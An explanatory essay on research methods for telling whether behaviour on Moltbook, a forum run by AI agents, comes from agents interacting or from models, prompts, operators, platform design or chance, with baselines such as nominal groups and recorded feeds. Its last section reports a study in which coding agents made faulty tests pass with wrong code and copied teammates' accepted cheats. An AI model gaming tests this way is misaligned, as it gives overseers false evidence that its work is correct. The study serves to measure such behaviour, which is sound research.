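# Baselines for attributing social behaviour to interacting AI agents

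## What has to be shown before interaction gets the credit

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site where the accounts belong to AI agents and people may only read. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can read and post without a person approving each step. Matt Schlicht opened the site on 28 January 2026, and within days its agents were posting about their own consciousness, how to govern themselves, and a lobster-themed religion. These posts may have been signs of a society forming, but language models may also simply write that way on a forum, or people may have told the agents to write such posts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a *baseline*, a comparison condition that keeps every suspected cause except the one being tested.

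### How an agent comes to post

A user has to send an agent to Moltbook. Most agents there run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays on in the background on its user's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks. The user points the agent to skill.md, a file on Moltbook's server with the commands for opening an account. The agent registers and receives an access key and a link. The user then claims the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis of the site by the Brazilian magazine Exame.

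The same file includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a list of chores that OpenClaw works through at set intervals. On each visit the agent downloads another file, heartbeat.md, and follows its steps, which are to check the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version with a visit every 30 minutes. In the version that the programmer Simon Willison copied out in the launch week, visits were at least four hours apart. The files also contain encouragements such as "be the friend who shows up". Nobody pays the agents to take part, but they act on these encouragements because language models tend to follow the instructions they are given.

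Users control an agent mainly through a standing prompt, often called a persona file, that sets its identity, interests and manners. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) therefore attribute each agent's behaviour jointly to its model, the site's files and the user's prompt. They had no access to the models or prompts behind the accounts, so they could not separate what agents did by themselves from what people had them do.

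Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of July the site held 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 accounts. Only a quarter of those accounts had ever written a comment. On 1 October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified human owner. Exame sampled 24,538 posts from the whole period and found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the top ten in the viral phase. References to the lobster religion fell from 16.7% of sampled posts to 0.7%, while discussion of how to engineer agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

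### The claim that a society appeared

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest cases that the agents formed a society. It draws on a public archive of the site's first nine days, which covers 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It reports that agents "spontaneously develop governance, economies, tribal identities, and organized religion within 3–5 days". In its three-phase account, agents bonded as a tribe in the first two days and built institutions on days three and four, and the society was stable from day five. The religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god named Lorb and a doctrine about memory surviving in backup files.

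In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also argue that the agents' talk was social but their interaction had little social structure, a gap they call an "illusion of sociality". Of all comments, 88.8% replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and no thread went deeper than four levels. Nearly half the communities became inactive within an hour of their creation. About half the comments were exact copies of a template, and one template appeared 10,637 times. It was also rare for both agents in a pair to reply to each other.

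The evidence for the institutions is a keyword count. The researchers searched all posts and comments for words in ten categories and found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of economy and 19,988 of religion. These counts show what the agents wrote about, but not whether any agent followed a rule, kept a contract or held a belief because another agent did. It also isn't always clear what a keyword match means. More than half the posts contained a word on the paper's cryptocurrency list, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this is largely because the list included "MOLT" and the site is called Moltbook.

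The paper compares Moltbook with human platforms, mainly through earlier studies of Reddit. It does not compare Moltbook's agents with similar agents that posted without live peers, so "spontaneously" describes how the posts looked from outside. The paper leaves open whether the agents coordinated around shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data, and it lists as a limitation that it observed correlations, not causes.

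The three phases show why the missing comparison matters. Identity talk ran at 47–67% in the first two days, "as agents introduce themselves", and later fell to 14%. Agents that never read one another could produce much the same curve if each introduced itself and then moved on to other subjects, since nearly all of them are new at the start. This may not be what happened, but the curve alone does not favour maturing institutions over independent introductions.

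### Six places a pattern can come from

Suppose thirty pupils hand in essays and six essays contain the same odd phrase. The teacher might guess that the pupils passed drafts around and the phrase caught on. This explanation attributes the shared phrase to *interaction*, and people tend to explain agreement between AI agents the same way.

But perhaps all thirty had the same English teacher for years, a teacher who was fond of the phrase, and each of the six would have written it alone in a locked room. For agents the counterpart is the *model prior*: what a model tends to produce from its training alone, before it has read anything from other agents. Or the phrase was on the assignment sheet, which corresponds to the *prompts*. Or one older sister wrote four of the essays. She stands for the *operator*, the person or organisation that sets up an agent, writes its instructions and may prompt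 it directly. (Prompts and operators overlap, but a standing instruction can sit untouched for months, while an operator can step in on a Tuesday afternoon and dictate a post, or run forty accounts.)

The school's essay software might also have suggested the phrase through autocomplete. That would be *platform design*, meaning the rules and software that determine what agents see (including any suggestions from the site), when they act and what actions they can take. The last candidate is *chance*. A teacher who reads thousands of sentences a year will occasionally meet the same odd phrase several times by coincidence, and will remember it but not the phrases that didn't recur.

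Each of the six could plausibly have played a part in the lobster religion. Some agents may well have read a post about Crustafarianism and taken it up. Language models have also learned from a great deal of human text about religion, including parody religions. A persona file can make an agent a prophet, and a person can tell an agent to found a church. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked in North American and European business hours, which hints at the involvement of human operators, since software can run at any hour. The platform's design also suggested the theme. OpenClaw was earlier called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and the name Moltbook introduces visitors to the idea of moulting before they read a single post. Chance may have determined which of 3,790 communities drew attention and which stayed empty.

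More than one of these sources can contribute to the same behaviour. For example, the lobster jokes can come from a model prior and spread through interaction. All six sources leave the same trace in an archive of posts, so the archive alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### The interaction effect

The quantity of interest is a difference between two situations. Let $Y$ be some outcome measured on a whole group, say the share of agents that by day five profess the same religion. Write $Y(1)$ for its value when the agents have live peers, which can respond to them, and $Y(0)$ for its value when they do not. Let $m$, $p$, $o$ and $d$ stand for the models, the prompts, the operators' conduct and the platform design. The *interaction effect* is then

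$$\Delta(m,p,o,d) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1;\,m,p,o,d)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0;\,m,p,o,d)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over chance variation in the words a model picks, the order in which agents wake up, and which post happens to be at the top of a feed. The other four sources have the same values in both terms, so the subtraction cancels whatever they would produce without live interaction.

Suppose 30% of agents profess a religion with live peers and 28% profess it without them. The interaction effect is then two percentage points, but researchers who looked only at the live site would see 30% and might credit interaction with all of it. The effect can also be negative. If 45% of agents would have professed the religion without live peers, then interaction reduced the share by 15 percentage points, even though 30% of agents on the live site still profess it.

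The definition is counterfactual because no group can both have and lack live peers over the same five days. Researchers therefore have to estimate the two terms from different groups, and most of the difficulty is in making those groups alike in every other respect.

First, the outcome $Y$ has to be something that could occur with or without live peers. Agents without live peers cannot exchange replies, so a study that measures back-and-forth conversation will find a trivial interaction effect. Topics, vocabulary, stated beliefs and choices between options are better outcomes, because an agent can produce any of them alone.

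$Y$ is also a property of a group, such as consensus or division into factions, which an agent working alone can't have. To obtain $Y(0)$, researchers let agents work separately and pool their output as if they had worked together. The pooled set is called a *nominal group*. If twelve of twenty solitary agents invent a crustacean god, the nominal group has a 60% majority faith even though its members never interacted.

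The baseline also depends on what the solitary agents see. On an empty site, an agent instructed to read the feed and comment on it has nothing to read. It can instead be shown a *recorded feed* of posts saved from another run or site, which it can read but cannot affect. Comparing interacting agents with agents on an empty site mixes the effect of having something to read with the effect of having peers that respond. Comparing them with agents shown a recorded feed comes closer to isolating the effect of peers responding. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a study that reports an interaction effect has to specify which it used.

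Finally, $\Delta$ depends on the values inside the brackets, so an effect found with one model and one set of prompts has been shown only for that model and those prompts. Moltbook mixes many models and thousands of prompts, most of them unknown to researchers, so it is hard even to say which $\Delta$ a study there would estimate.

### Why a whole site counts as one observation

In an ordinary drug trial, statisticians assume that one patient's pill does not change another patient's blood pressure, so they can treat a thousand patients as a thousand observations. This assumption fails for interacting agents because their influence on one another is the subject of the study. One agent's post enters the next agent's feed, so a chance event early on can affect everything after it.

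The cost is easy to work out. Suppose that any two agents in the same run have a correlation of $\rho$ in the outcome. Then $n$ agents carry only as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.01$, far too weak to notice between any two accounts, the 27,269 agents in the archive that Zhang and colleagues used are worth about a hundred. A million more agents on the same site would not lift the figure above a hundred, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. And nobody can estimate this $\rho$ from one site, because whatever all its agents have in common looks, from inside, like a constant of nature.

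The unit of observation is the group or the run, and there has been only one Moltbook, so we can't tell how likely its lobster religion was. That would take *repeated worlds*, meaning several independent runs of the same population from the same starting conditions. If eight of ten runs produced a lobster religion, it would be a regular product of the set-up, but if only one did, the actual Moltbook's religion would be largely an accident of its history.

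Researchers must also assign whole runs, rather than individual accounts, to the two conditions. If half the accounts on a single site stopped seeing their peers' posts, the other half would still react to what the isolated half posted, so the two conditions would no longer be separate. Solitary agents do not affect one another, so a researcher can draw many nominal groups from one batch of them. Nearly all the expense comes from the interacting condition, where ten observations require ten populations.

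### Existence, resemblance and cause

Much of the disagreement about Moltbook comes from conflating three claims that each need separate evidence: that a pattern exists, that it resembles a human pattern, and that interaction caused it.

Showing that a pattern exists is a measurement problem, and it is harder than it sounds. The Crustafarian community had 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the period that Zhang and colleagues studied, or about one in nine hundred of the site's posts. Exame's keyword search found references to the same religion in 16.7% of the early posts in its sample. The religion may have spread far beyond its own community, or the keyword list may have been too broad. Goyal and colleagues at first found that Moltbook's communities looked much alike in content. But a third of the agents in their data posted in more than one of the five communities under study, compared with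 0.5% of Reddit users, and this overlap accounted for most of the similarity. When the researchers kept only agents that posted in a single community, Moltbook's communities were at least as distinct in topic as Reddit's.

One tool for this stage is a *null model*, a randomised version of the data that keeps some of its features and destroys others. Researchers use it to see what would appear without the mechanism they are studying. For example, Di Ciocco and colleagues kept each account's number of comments but scattered the comments at random over communities, to check whether accounts might seem devoted to a few communities only because they had made few comments.

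How closely agents' behaviour resembles human behaviour depends heavily on which statistic is compared. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Giordano De Marzo, Andres Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over four million posts and found that a few accounts produced most of the activity, a few posts drew most of the popularity, and attention to posts faded over time, much as on human sites. They concluded that the agents' collective dynamics share structural similarities with human social systems. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities, and found that Reddit's communities matched their names more closely and were more distinct from one another. These results are compatible, because a platform can resemble human sites in how unevenly activity is distributed and still differ from them in what its communities are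 for.

Neither result bears directly on cause. Accounts that run on schedules of different speeds will produce unequal activity even if they never read each other's posts. A lack of conversation also doesn't rule out social influence. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found short paths between agents but little sustained exchange. It allows that Moltbook may be a thin imitation of human behaviour online, or that agents may have a social behaviour of their own that looks little like human conversation. Zhang and colleagues' evidence of hollowness has the same limit. An agent could read a post, adopt its creed and never reply to anyone, so shallow threads are much weaker evidence against influence than against conversation.

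Li, Li and Zhou (2026) come closer to the causal question in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They turned each post into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the vectors for each day. After the first burst, the daily average hardly moved, though individual posts stayed far apart. Thousands of unconnected writers would also produce a steady average, because the mean of many independent draws from the same mix of sources barely changes from day to day, and Li and colleagues did not treat it as consensus. They then tested whether agents adapted to feedback and to the agents they dealt with, and found very little sign of it. Each agent's drift looked like a property of its model or its initial prompt. This is evidence against a large interaction effect on what agents write about, but it comes from a live site, where researchers have to infer what an agent would have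 written without peers.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers use "emergent" in at least two senses. The first is a population-wide pattern that arises from purely local interactions, without a central institution. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) use the word this way in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, which defends an experiment in which pairs of agents settled on shared names. The second is a change in behaviour beyond what the model would have done alone. Li and colleagues use this sense when they define "AI socialization" as adaptation that sustained interaction induces, beyond an agent's own drift and outside influences. The interaction effect measures this second kind of emergence.

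Agents can behave in ways they would not on their own without the change arising from purely local interactions. Suppose a site shows every agent the day's most popular post, and all of them adopt its slogan, which none would have used on its own. The change did not arise from purely local interactions, because the site gathered everybody's votes and broadcast the result. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that many researchers speak of emergence in such cases, but that strictly, a mechanism that reports the state of the whole population prevents a test of whether local incentives were enough.

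Suppose agents talk only in pairs, with no ranking and no announcements, and all end up calling a thing by the same name. If each of them would have picked that name alone, the interactions contributed nothing and $\Delta$ is zero, even though the result looks like a textbook case of global order from local interaction. The definition in terms of local interaction requires the interactions to *lead to* the order, so on a careful reading this case fails it as well. But a record of the conversations would not show the failure, so the agents also have to be tested alone.

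Moltbook is a poor place to look for order arising purely from local interaction, because it has votes, trending feeds and an instruction file that all agents download from one server. Interaction there could still change agents' behaviour beyond what the models would do alone. Someone could test for this by giving similar agents the same files and prompts but no live contact with other agents.

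## The same model posting without live peers

The most direct way to learn what Moltbook's agents would have written without each other is to run similar agents alone and pool their posts. Psychologists worked out the logic of this comparison for people in the 1950s.

### Nominal groups

In a 1957 book, Alex Osborn promoted brainstorming, in which a group calls out ideas, the wilder the better, and nobody criticises them. He claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas this way as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim in 1958. Four people will nearly always have more ideas than one, whether or not they help each other, so comparing a group with a single person would not have been a fair test. Instead, they had twelve groups of four men work on three problems together and another forty-eight men work on the same problems alone. They then randomly sorted the forty-eight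 into twelve "nominal" groups, which existed only on paper, and pooled each group's ideas, counting an idea once even if several members had thought of it. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

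It was unclear why talking halved the number of ideas a group produced. In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe gave sixty students, in groups of four, 15 minutes to think of ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Real groups averaged 56 ideas and nominal groups 106. Other students sat in separate rooms and could not hear one another, but a panel of lights showed them when someone in their group was speaking, and they had to wait until the lights were off to speak. Their groups averaged 46 ideas. Groups told to ignore the lights averaged 103. So having to take turns was enough to produce the whole loss, even when students couldn't hear one another's ideas. There were only three groups per condition, but the gap is very large.

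A difference between real and nominal groups need not come from what the members tell each other. Agents on Moltbook act at each scheduled heartbeat. If solitary agents can post at any time, the comparison mixes the effect of having peers with the effect of the schedule, so the solitary agents need the same schedule.

The rule for pooling also has to suit the outcome being measured. Taylor and colleagues removed duplicates to count different ideas, but a researcher who studies agreement has to keep them because each duplicate is an instance of agreement.

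*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) applies the same device to conversations in reference games, in which one player describes something so that the other can pick it out. It compares real pairs with pseudo-pairs, whose members did not play with each other. Among people, the share of turns with overlapping wording rose from about 10% to over 30% across thirty rounds in real pairs and stayed near zero in pseudo-pairs. Among agents, it was between 95% and 100% in both. Someone who saw only the agents' real pairs might well have attributed their almost perfect alignment to the conversation. A measure this close to its maximum can't detect much of an interaction effect even if there is one, so the result mainly shows that the raw overlap was weak evidence that the agents influenced each other.

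### The music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, applied the same logic to a setting closer to a platform than a brainstorming session is, where songs that are already popular can become more popular because of it. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands, and 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to the songs, rate them and download them. The experimenters randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. They split the rest evenly among eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

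They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 1,400 people in the independent condition and 700 in each world. In the first run, everyone saw the songs in a random order. In the second, people in the worlds saw the songs listed by popularity, which made the counts harder to overlook but also changed which songs people saw first.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both runs, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition, and the worlds were more unequal in the second run than in the first. Success was also harder to predict, since a song's share differed more between two worlds than between two halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was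 possible. Seeing the counts changed which songs people downloaded but hardly changed how many. In the first run, people in both conditions listened to just under four songs on average and downloaded about one.

Salganik and colleagues made the independent condition twice the size of a world so that they could split it at random into two groups as large as a world and measure how much a song's share differed between them. They also used the halves to compare inequality fairly. Small samples look unequal by chance. For example, ten downloads spread over 48 songs leave at least 38 songs with none, even if listeners like all the songs equally. A group of 1,400 would therefore have looked more equal than a world of 700 even if social influence had no effect. The researchers instead computed the Gini coefficient for one half and averaged the result over 1,000 random splits. They needed only one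 independent group because its members could not affect each other.

The only difference in the independent condition was that visitors did not see download counts. In both conditions, visitors could take part only once and could not write to each other. Agents on a discussion site read whole posts, return many times, and build up a history, so a baseline for them has to account for more.

### From an empty site to a live one

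An agent on a live site can read its own old posts, read other agents' posts and receive replies. A single condition in which the agent posts alone would remove all three at once. Researchers learn more if they start with none of them and add one at a time, which gives four conditions.

| Condition | What the agent can read | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Empty site | Its instructions and the site's files | Starting point: model prior, prompt and platform text |
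| Own posts | Also everything it has posted so far | The agent's own history |
| Recorded feed | Also posts saved from another run, which it cannot affect | Exposure to other agents' text |
| Live exchange | Also new posts from agents that can read and answer it | Mutual response |

Write $Y_E$, $Y_O$, $Y_R$ and $Y_L$ for the average outcome in the four conditions, in the order of the table. The whole distance from an empty site to a live one then splits into three steps:

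$$Y_L - Y_E = (Y_O - Y_E) + (Y_R - Y_O) + (Y_L - Y_R).$$

The difference $Y_L - Y_R$ isolates the effect of mutual response, provided the recorded feed differs from the live one only in that it cannot react.

An agent's own posts get a separate condition because they can affect what it writes next. A language model's next words depend on everything in its context, the text it is given when it writes. If an agent mentions lobsters in its first post and reads that post before writing the second, it becomes more likely to mention lobsters again. After ten posts, the agent may look devoted to the subject even though nobody else has encouraged it.

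Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, provide evidence of how much an agent's own text can change its answers. They made eight copies of one model, gave each half a different private briefing about how to divide a grant budget, and had the copies talk in pairs within each half for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The outcome was how far its answers moved, summed over five traits. Copies that received a briefing but never talked moved by 0.76 on average, and copies that talked moved by 1.68, which looks like an interaction effect of 0.92.

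However, Zheng and colleagues also had copies spend the 30 rounds writing to themselves, with the same number of calls to the model. Those copies moved by 1.45. Three quarters of the shift therefore appeared without any partner, and the remaining 0.23 has a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.48. A second scenario, about a budget for retraining workers, gave almost the same figures. These results support the conclusion that thirty rounds of writing change a model's answers and that partners may add a little, which is weaker than Zheng and colleagues' claim that the drift comes from interaction. However, the wording of the copies' beliefs about the budget became more alike within each half only when they talked.

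*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from social learning research between observational and interactive learning. In observational learning, one individual learns by watching another, which can happen through a video. In interactive learning, everyone is a source and a receiver at the same time. The next condition, the recorded feed, allows only observational learning.

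Replacing the agent's own posts with a recorded feed also changes both who wrote the text it reads and who it thinks wrote it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests these separately. Models in a strategic game received their partner's real message, filler text laid out like a partner's message, or their own text presented as the partner's. For a Qwen model, the real message reduced expected switching between moves by 12.9 points, and the model's own text under the partner's name reduced it by 13.1. The filler text increased it by 8.2. When the partner's text appeared as the model's own message, the reduction was only 4.4 points. Three other models showed much smaller effects from the latest message, so this result may be specific to Qwen. Still, it takes little work to add a version of the own-posts condition in which the agent's old posts carry another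 account's name.

Studies that skip the middle conditions can report only the total effect. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, ran groups of twelve agents for six rounds of short posts about platform policy. Some groups saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by peers' likes. The feed made the agents' final posts slightly more alike in wording, by 0.008 in four small models and 0.011 in three larger ones, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. The effect was reliable in both sets. Usman and Williamson note that their comparison combines seeing peers' posts with seeing them ranked. It also combines reading peers with having peers that react, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the effect.

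### An example with invented numbers

Suppose agents on a live site keep writing "the shell remembers", and a researcher wants to know how much of this is due to interaction. (The phrase and all the figures are invented.) The researcher runs ten live groups of fifty agents. For each solitary condition, they run five hundred agents, each alone, and sort them into ten nominal groups of fifty. Every agent writes ten posts, and the outcome is the share of agents that use the phrase at least once.

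| Condition | Share of agents using the phrase (invented) |
|---|---|
| Empty site | 12% |
| Own posts | 15% |
| Recorded feed, saved from other live groups | 24% |
| Live exchange | 30% |

Of the 30 points on the live site, 12 also appear on an empty site, so they come from the model, its prompt or the site's files. Reading its own posts makes an agent more likely to use the phrase, which adds 3 points, and reading other agents' posts adds 9. That leaves 6 points for mutual response, which is a third of the 18-point rise over the empty site and a fifth of the live site's total.

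The 6 points also need a margin of error, and the group is the unit. Suppose the share varies between live groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between recorded-feed groups with a standard deviation of 6. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{10} + \frac{6^2}{10}} \approx 3.7 \text{ points},$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14. Ten groups per condition are too few to tell whether mutual response contributed anything. Forty per condition would narrow the interval to roughly 2 to 10.

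The comparison has to measure how often the phrase appears in each set of posts, not only whether it appears. If each solitary agent has a 12% chance of using it, a nominal group of fifty will contain it at least once with probability $1 - 0.88^{50}$, or 99.8%. Researchers also have to choose the phrase in advance. If they pick the most popular phrase on the live site and then look for it in the solitary posts, they will usually find it less often there because they picked it for its popularity. Choosing the phrase from one live group and measuring it in the others avoids this.

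### Whether a recorded feed is already social

One objection to the 24% in this example is that the recorded posts came from live groups, where agents had already picked up the phrase from each other. An agent that copies the phrase from the recording is responding indirectly to social influence, so subtracting the recorded-feed condition removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

This is correct, and the researcher can measure how much it matters by making a second recording from the posts of agents that worked alone. Those posts reflect the model's habits but not the effects of interaction. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 17% of agents use the phrase after reading this second recording. Then 2 points come from reading other agents' posts at all (17 against 15), 7 come from reading posts shaped by interaction (24 against 17), and 6 come from mutual response (30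 against 24). Interaction now accounts for 13 of the 18 points (7 plus 6). Someone who treats every effect of other agents' words as social would count 15 points, and someone who asks only about mutual response would still count 6.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulations of human social behaviour, defines interaction more narrowly: it requires agents to react to what particular others do, or to an environment that others have changed. It classes pasting a summary of peers' choices into a single agent's prompt as pseudo-interaction. A recorded feed contains posts by particular agents, so it is a better substitute for live peers than a line stating that ten others chose A. But the definition still supports treating a recorded feed as a baseline when the claim is about a society of agents that adjust to one another.

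On a large site, the choice of recording can determine the result. One account among ten thousand hardly changes what it will read tomorrow, so a recording of the live site would look almost the same to it as a live feed. The difference $Y_L - Y_R$ could then be close to zero even if the whole fashion arose from agents copying each other, because the recording would already contain that copying. For a site of Moltbook's size, a recording made from solitary posts is the more informative baseline. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* describes many accounts reacting to the same prominent posts without engaging one another, a pattern that a recorded feed can reproduce in full.

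If all fifty members of a nominal group read the same recording, they may agree only because they read the same thing. The researcher can measure how much agreement a common feed produces by comparing nominal groups whose members all read the same recording with nominal groups whose members each read a different one.

A researcher can build a recorded feed by taking everything one live agent saw and showing it, visit by visit, to a solitary agent with the same model and prompt. The researcher has to remove replies addressed to the original agent, or the new agent will see answers to posts it never wrote. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used a similar design with human participants. Some discussed a dilemma with a chatbot, and others read a fixed AI-written text with the same heading and message format but no box for typing. The fixed text blended material from several companies' models,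 so the two conditions differed in wording as well as in whether people could answer.

### What the two conditions must have in common

The *model version* is easy to get wrong, because companies update models without changing their names and retire old names. In Zheng and colleagues' DeepSeek runs, the live copies used the identifier deepseek-chat, the silent copies used deepseek-v4-flash, and nobody recorded the exact versions. Any difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the model. Alternating live and solitary runs on the same days is a simple protection, because an unannounced update would then affect both.

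*Sampling settings* control how a model picks each word. The main one is temperature. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. If solitary agents ran at a low temperature and live agents at a high one, the solitary agents would repeat one another more, which could hide a real interaction effect. Keeping the temperature of the conversation separate from that of the test also helps. Zheng and colleagues let their copies talk at 0.7 and later repeated the questionnaire at zero. The gap between talking and silent copies was somewhat larger in the repeat than before.

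An agent's *memory*, the notes and history it carries between sessions, can affect its behaviour more than its prompt does. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the memory and conversation history of two agents, left their personas in place, and ran them for another 24 hours. One account sent 1,148 directed messages with the other agent's memory, compared with 53 in an undisturbed continuation, and 37% of the 1,148 went to the other agent's old partners. A solitary agent that starts each day with a blank memory is therefore a poor match for a live agent that keeps its memory. Both need the same memory software, the same limits and the same number of sessions to fill it.

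*Context length* is harder to match, because live agents have more to read. In Zheng and colleagues' design, a talking copy wrote about three messages per round and received about three, whereas a solitary copy only wrote. Both made the same number of calls, but the talking copies probably had longer contexts by the end, and models can behave differently as their context fills up. A recorded feed largely solves this, since it supplies as much outside text as a live one. In the own-posts condition, the researcher can add neutral text to make up the difference.

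A difference in the *number of posts* can look like an effect of interaction. In the invented example, 12% of agents on an empty site used the phrase at least once in ten posts. If they had written twenty posts each, with the same chance per post, the share would have been $1 - 0.88^2$, or about 23%. Live agents that posted twice as often would therefore seem nearly twice as likely to use the phrase, even if their chance of using it in each post were unchanged.

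Holding the number of posts equal across the two conditions can remove part of the effect of interaction, though, because peers may make agents post more. It is best to report two results, one with each agent posting as often as it chooses and one with a fixed number of posts.

### Who the agent is told is reading

Live agents on Moltbook, unlike a model in an ordinary test, have also been led to expect an audience of other AI agents. A model told that it is on a network for AIs may write about consciousness or religion even without peers, since its training text contains plenty of fiction and speculation about what machines would say to each other. This *audience framing* comes from the prompt or the site's files, and its effect needs a separate comparison.

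That takes four conditions. Some agents get a description of an ordinary social-media site and others a description of a network for AI agents, in sentences of equal length, and each description comes both with and without live peers. Write $Y_{S0}$ and $Y_{S1}$ for the outcome under the ordinary description without and with peers, and $Y_{A0}$ and $Y_{A1}$ for the same under the AI-network description. The effect of the description alone is $Y_{A0} - Y_{S0}$. The interaction effect is $Y_{A1} - Y_{A0}$ on a network for AIs and $Y_{S1} - Y_{S0}$ on an ordinary site. The tempting comparison is between live agents on an AI network and a model asked to write some ordinary social-media posts, but it mixes the two effects:

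$$Y_{A1} - Y_{S0} = (Y_{A1} - Y_{A0}) + (Y_{A0} - Y_{S0}).$$

If solitary agents write about their inner lives when told that their readers are AIs, the last bracket is large, and researchers will wrongly attribute it to the peers.

Recorded feeds have to match what the agent is told about the site. If it is told that the site is an ordinary one, posts about context windows and being switched off will soon reveal that it isn't. A solitary agent also gets no replies, which might suggest that nobody else is there, but this is weak evidence because many posts on Moltbook itself get little or no response. A model may also infer that it is in an experiment, particularly if the set-up resembles a famous one.

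No published experiment seems to independently vary the AI-network description and the presence of live peers. Zhang and colleagues found suggestive evidence on Moltbook, where the agents that discussed consciousness the most interacted the least, which they call the "performative identity paradox". This pattern would be expected if the setting alone produced such talk. But the correlation has other explanations, such as a persona file that makes an agent both introspective and uninterested in replying.

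### Cheating among coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies a different subject but comes closest to a controlled test of framing without peers. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that correct code had to fail it. The agents were told not to give the tests any special treatment, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment beforehand.

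When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though the file was empty and no agent had seen anything from a teammate. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

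| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% (4 of 60) | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team, file still empty | 6% (4 of 68) | 33% (133 of 408) |

The four figures come from three experiments, so small differences mean little. But the sentence raised cheating a great deal whether or not the agent had a team, and being in a team did not raise it at all. Vaid describes this first cheating as spontaneous, which is true in the sense that nobody asked for it, but peers had no part in it. Anyone who compared only the solo agents with the teams would have wrongly attributed the cheating to peers.

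Seeing a cheat was associated with a much larger difference. In the teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. However, agents were not assigned to see a cheat; whether they saw one depended on what their teammates had done. Cheating may be more likely on some problems than others, so agents working on those problems would both see and commit more cheats.

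The experiments with planted files avoid this, because the experimenter decided what each agent saw. When the file contained one accepted cheat, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it did not. The share also rose among agents running gpt-4.1 (9% to 86%) and gpt-5.6-terra (17% to 58%). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. For gpt-5.6-luna, seeing one cheat therefore raised the rate by about 52 points. Comparing the 94% with the solo rate of 7% would give 87 points, but much of that gap comes from the sentence about acceptance.

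A planted file is a recorded feed, so these experiments show a strong effect of exposure but do not measure mutual response. One of them also included a version of the own-posts condition, in which the file presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. In that condition 72 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 84 of 84 when the file presented the same cheat as a teammate's work, so most of the copying did not depend on attributing the cheat to a teammate. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. The difference shrank to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes and not the original text.

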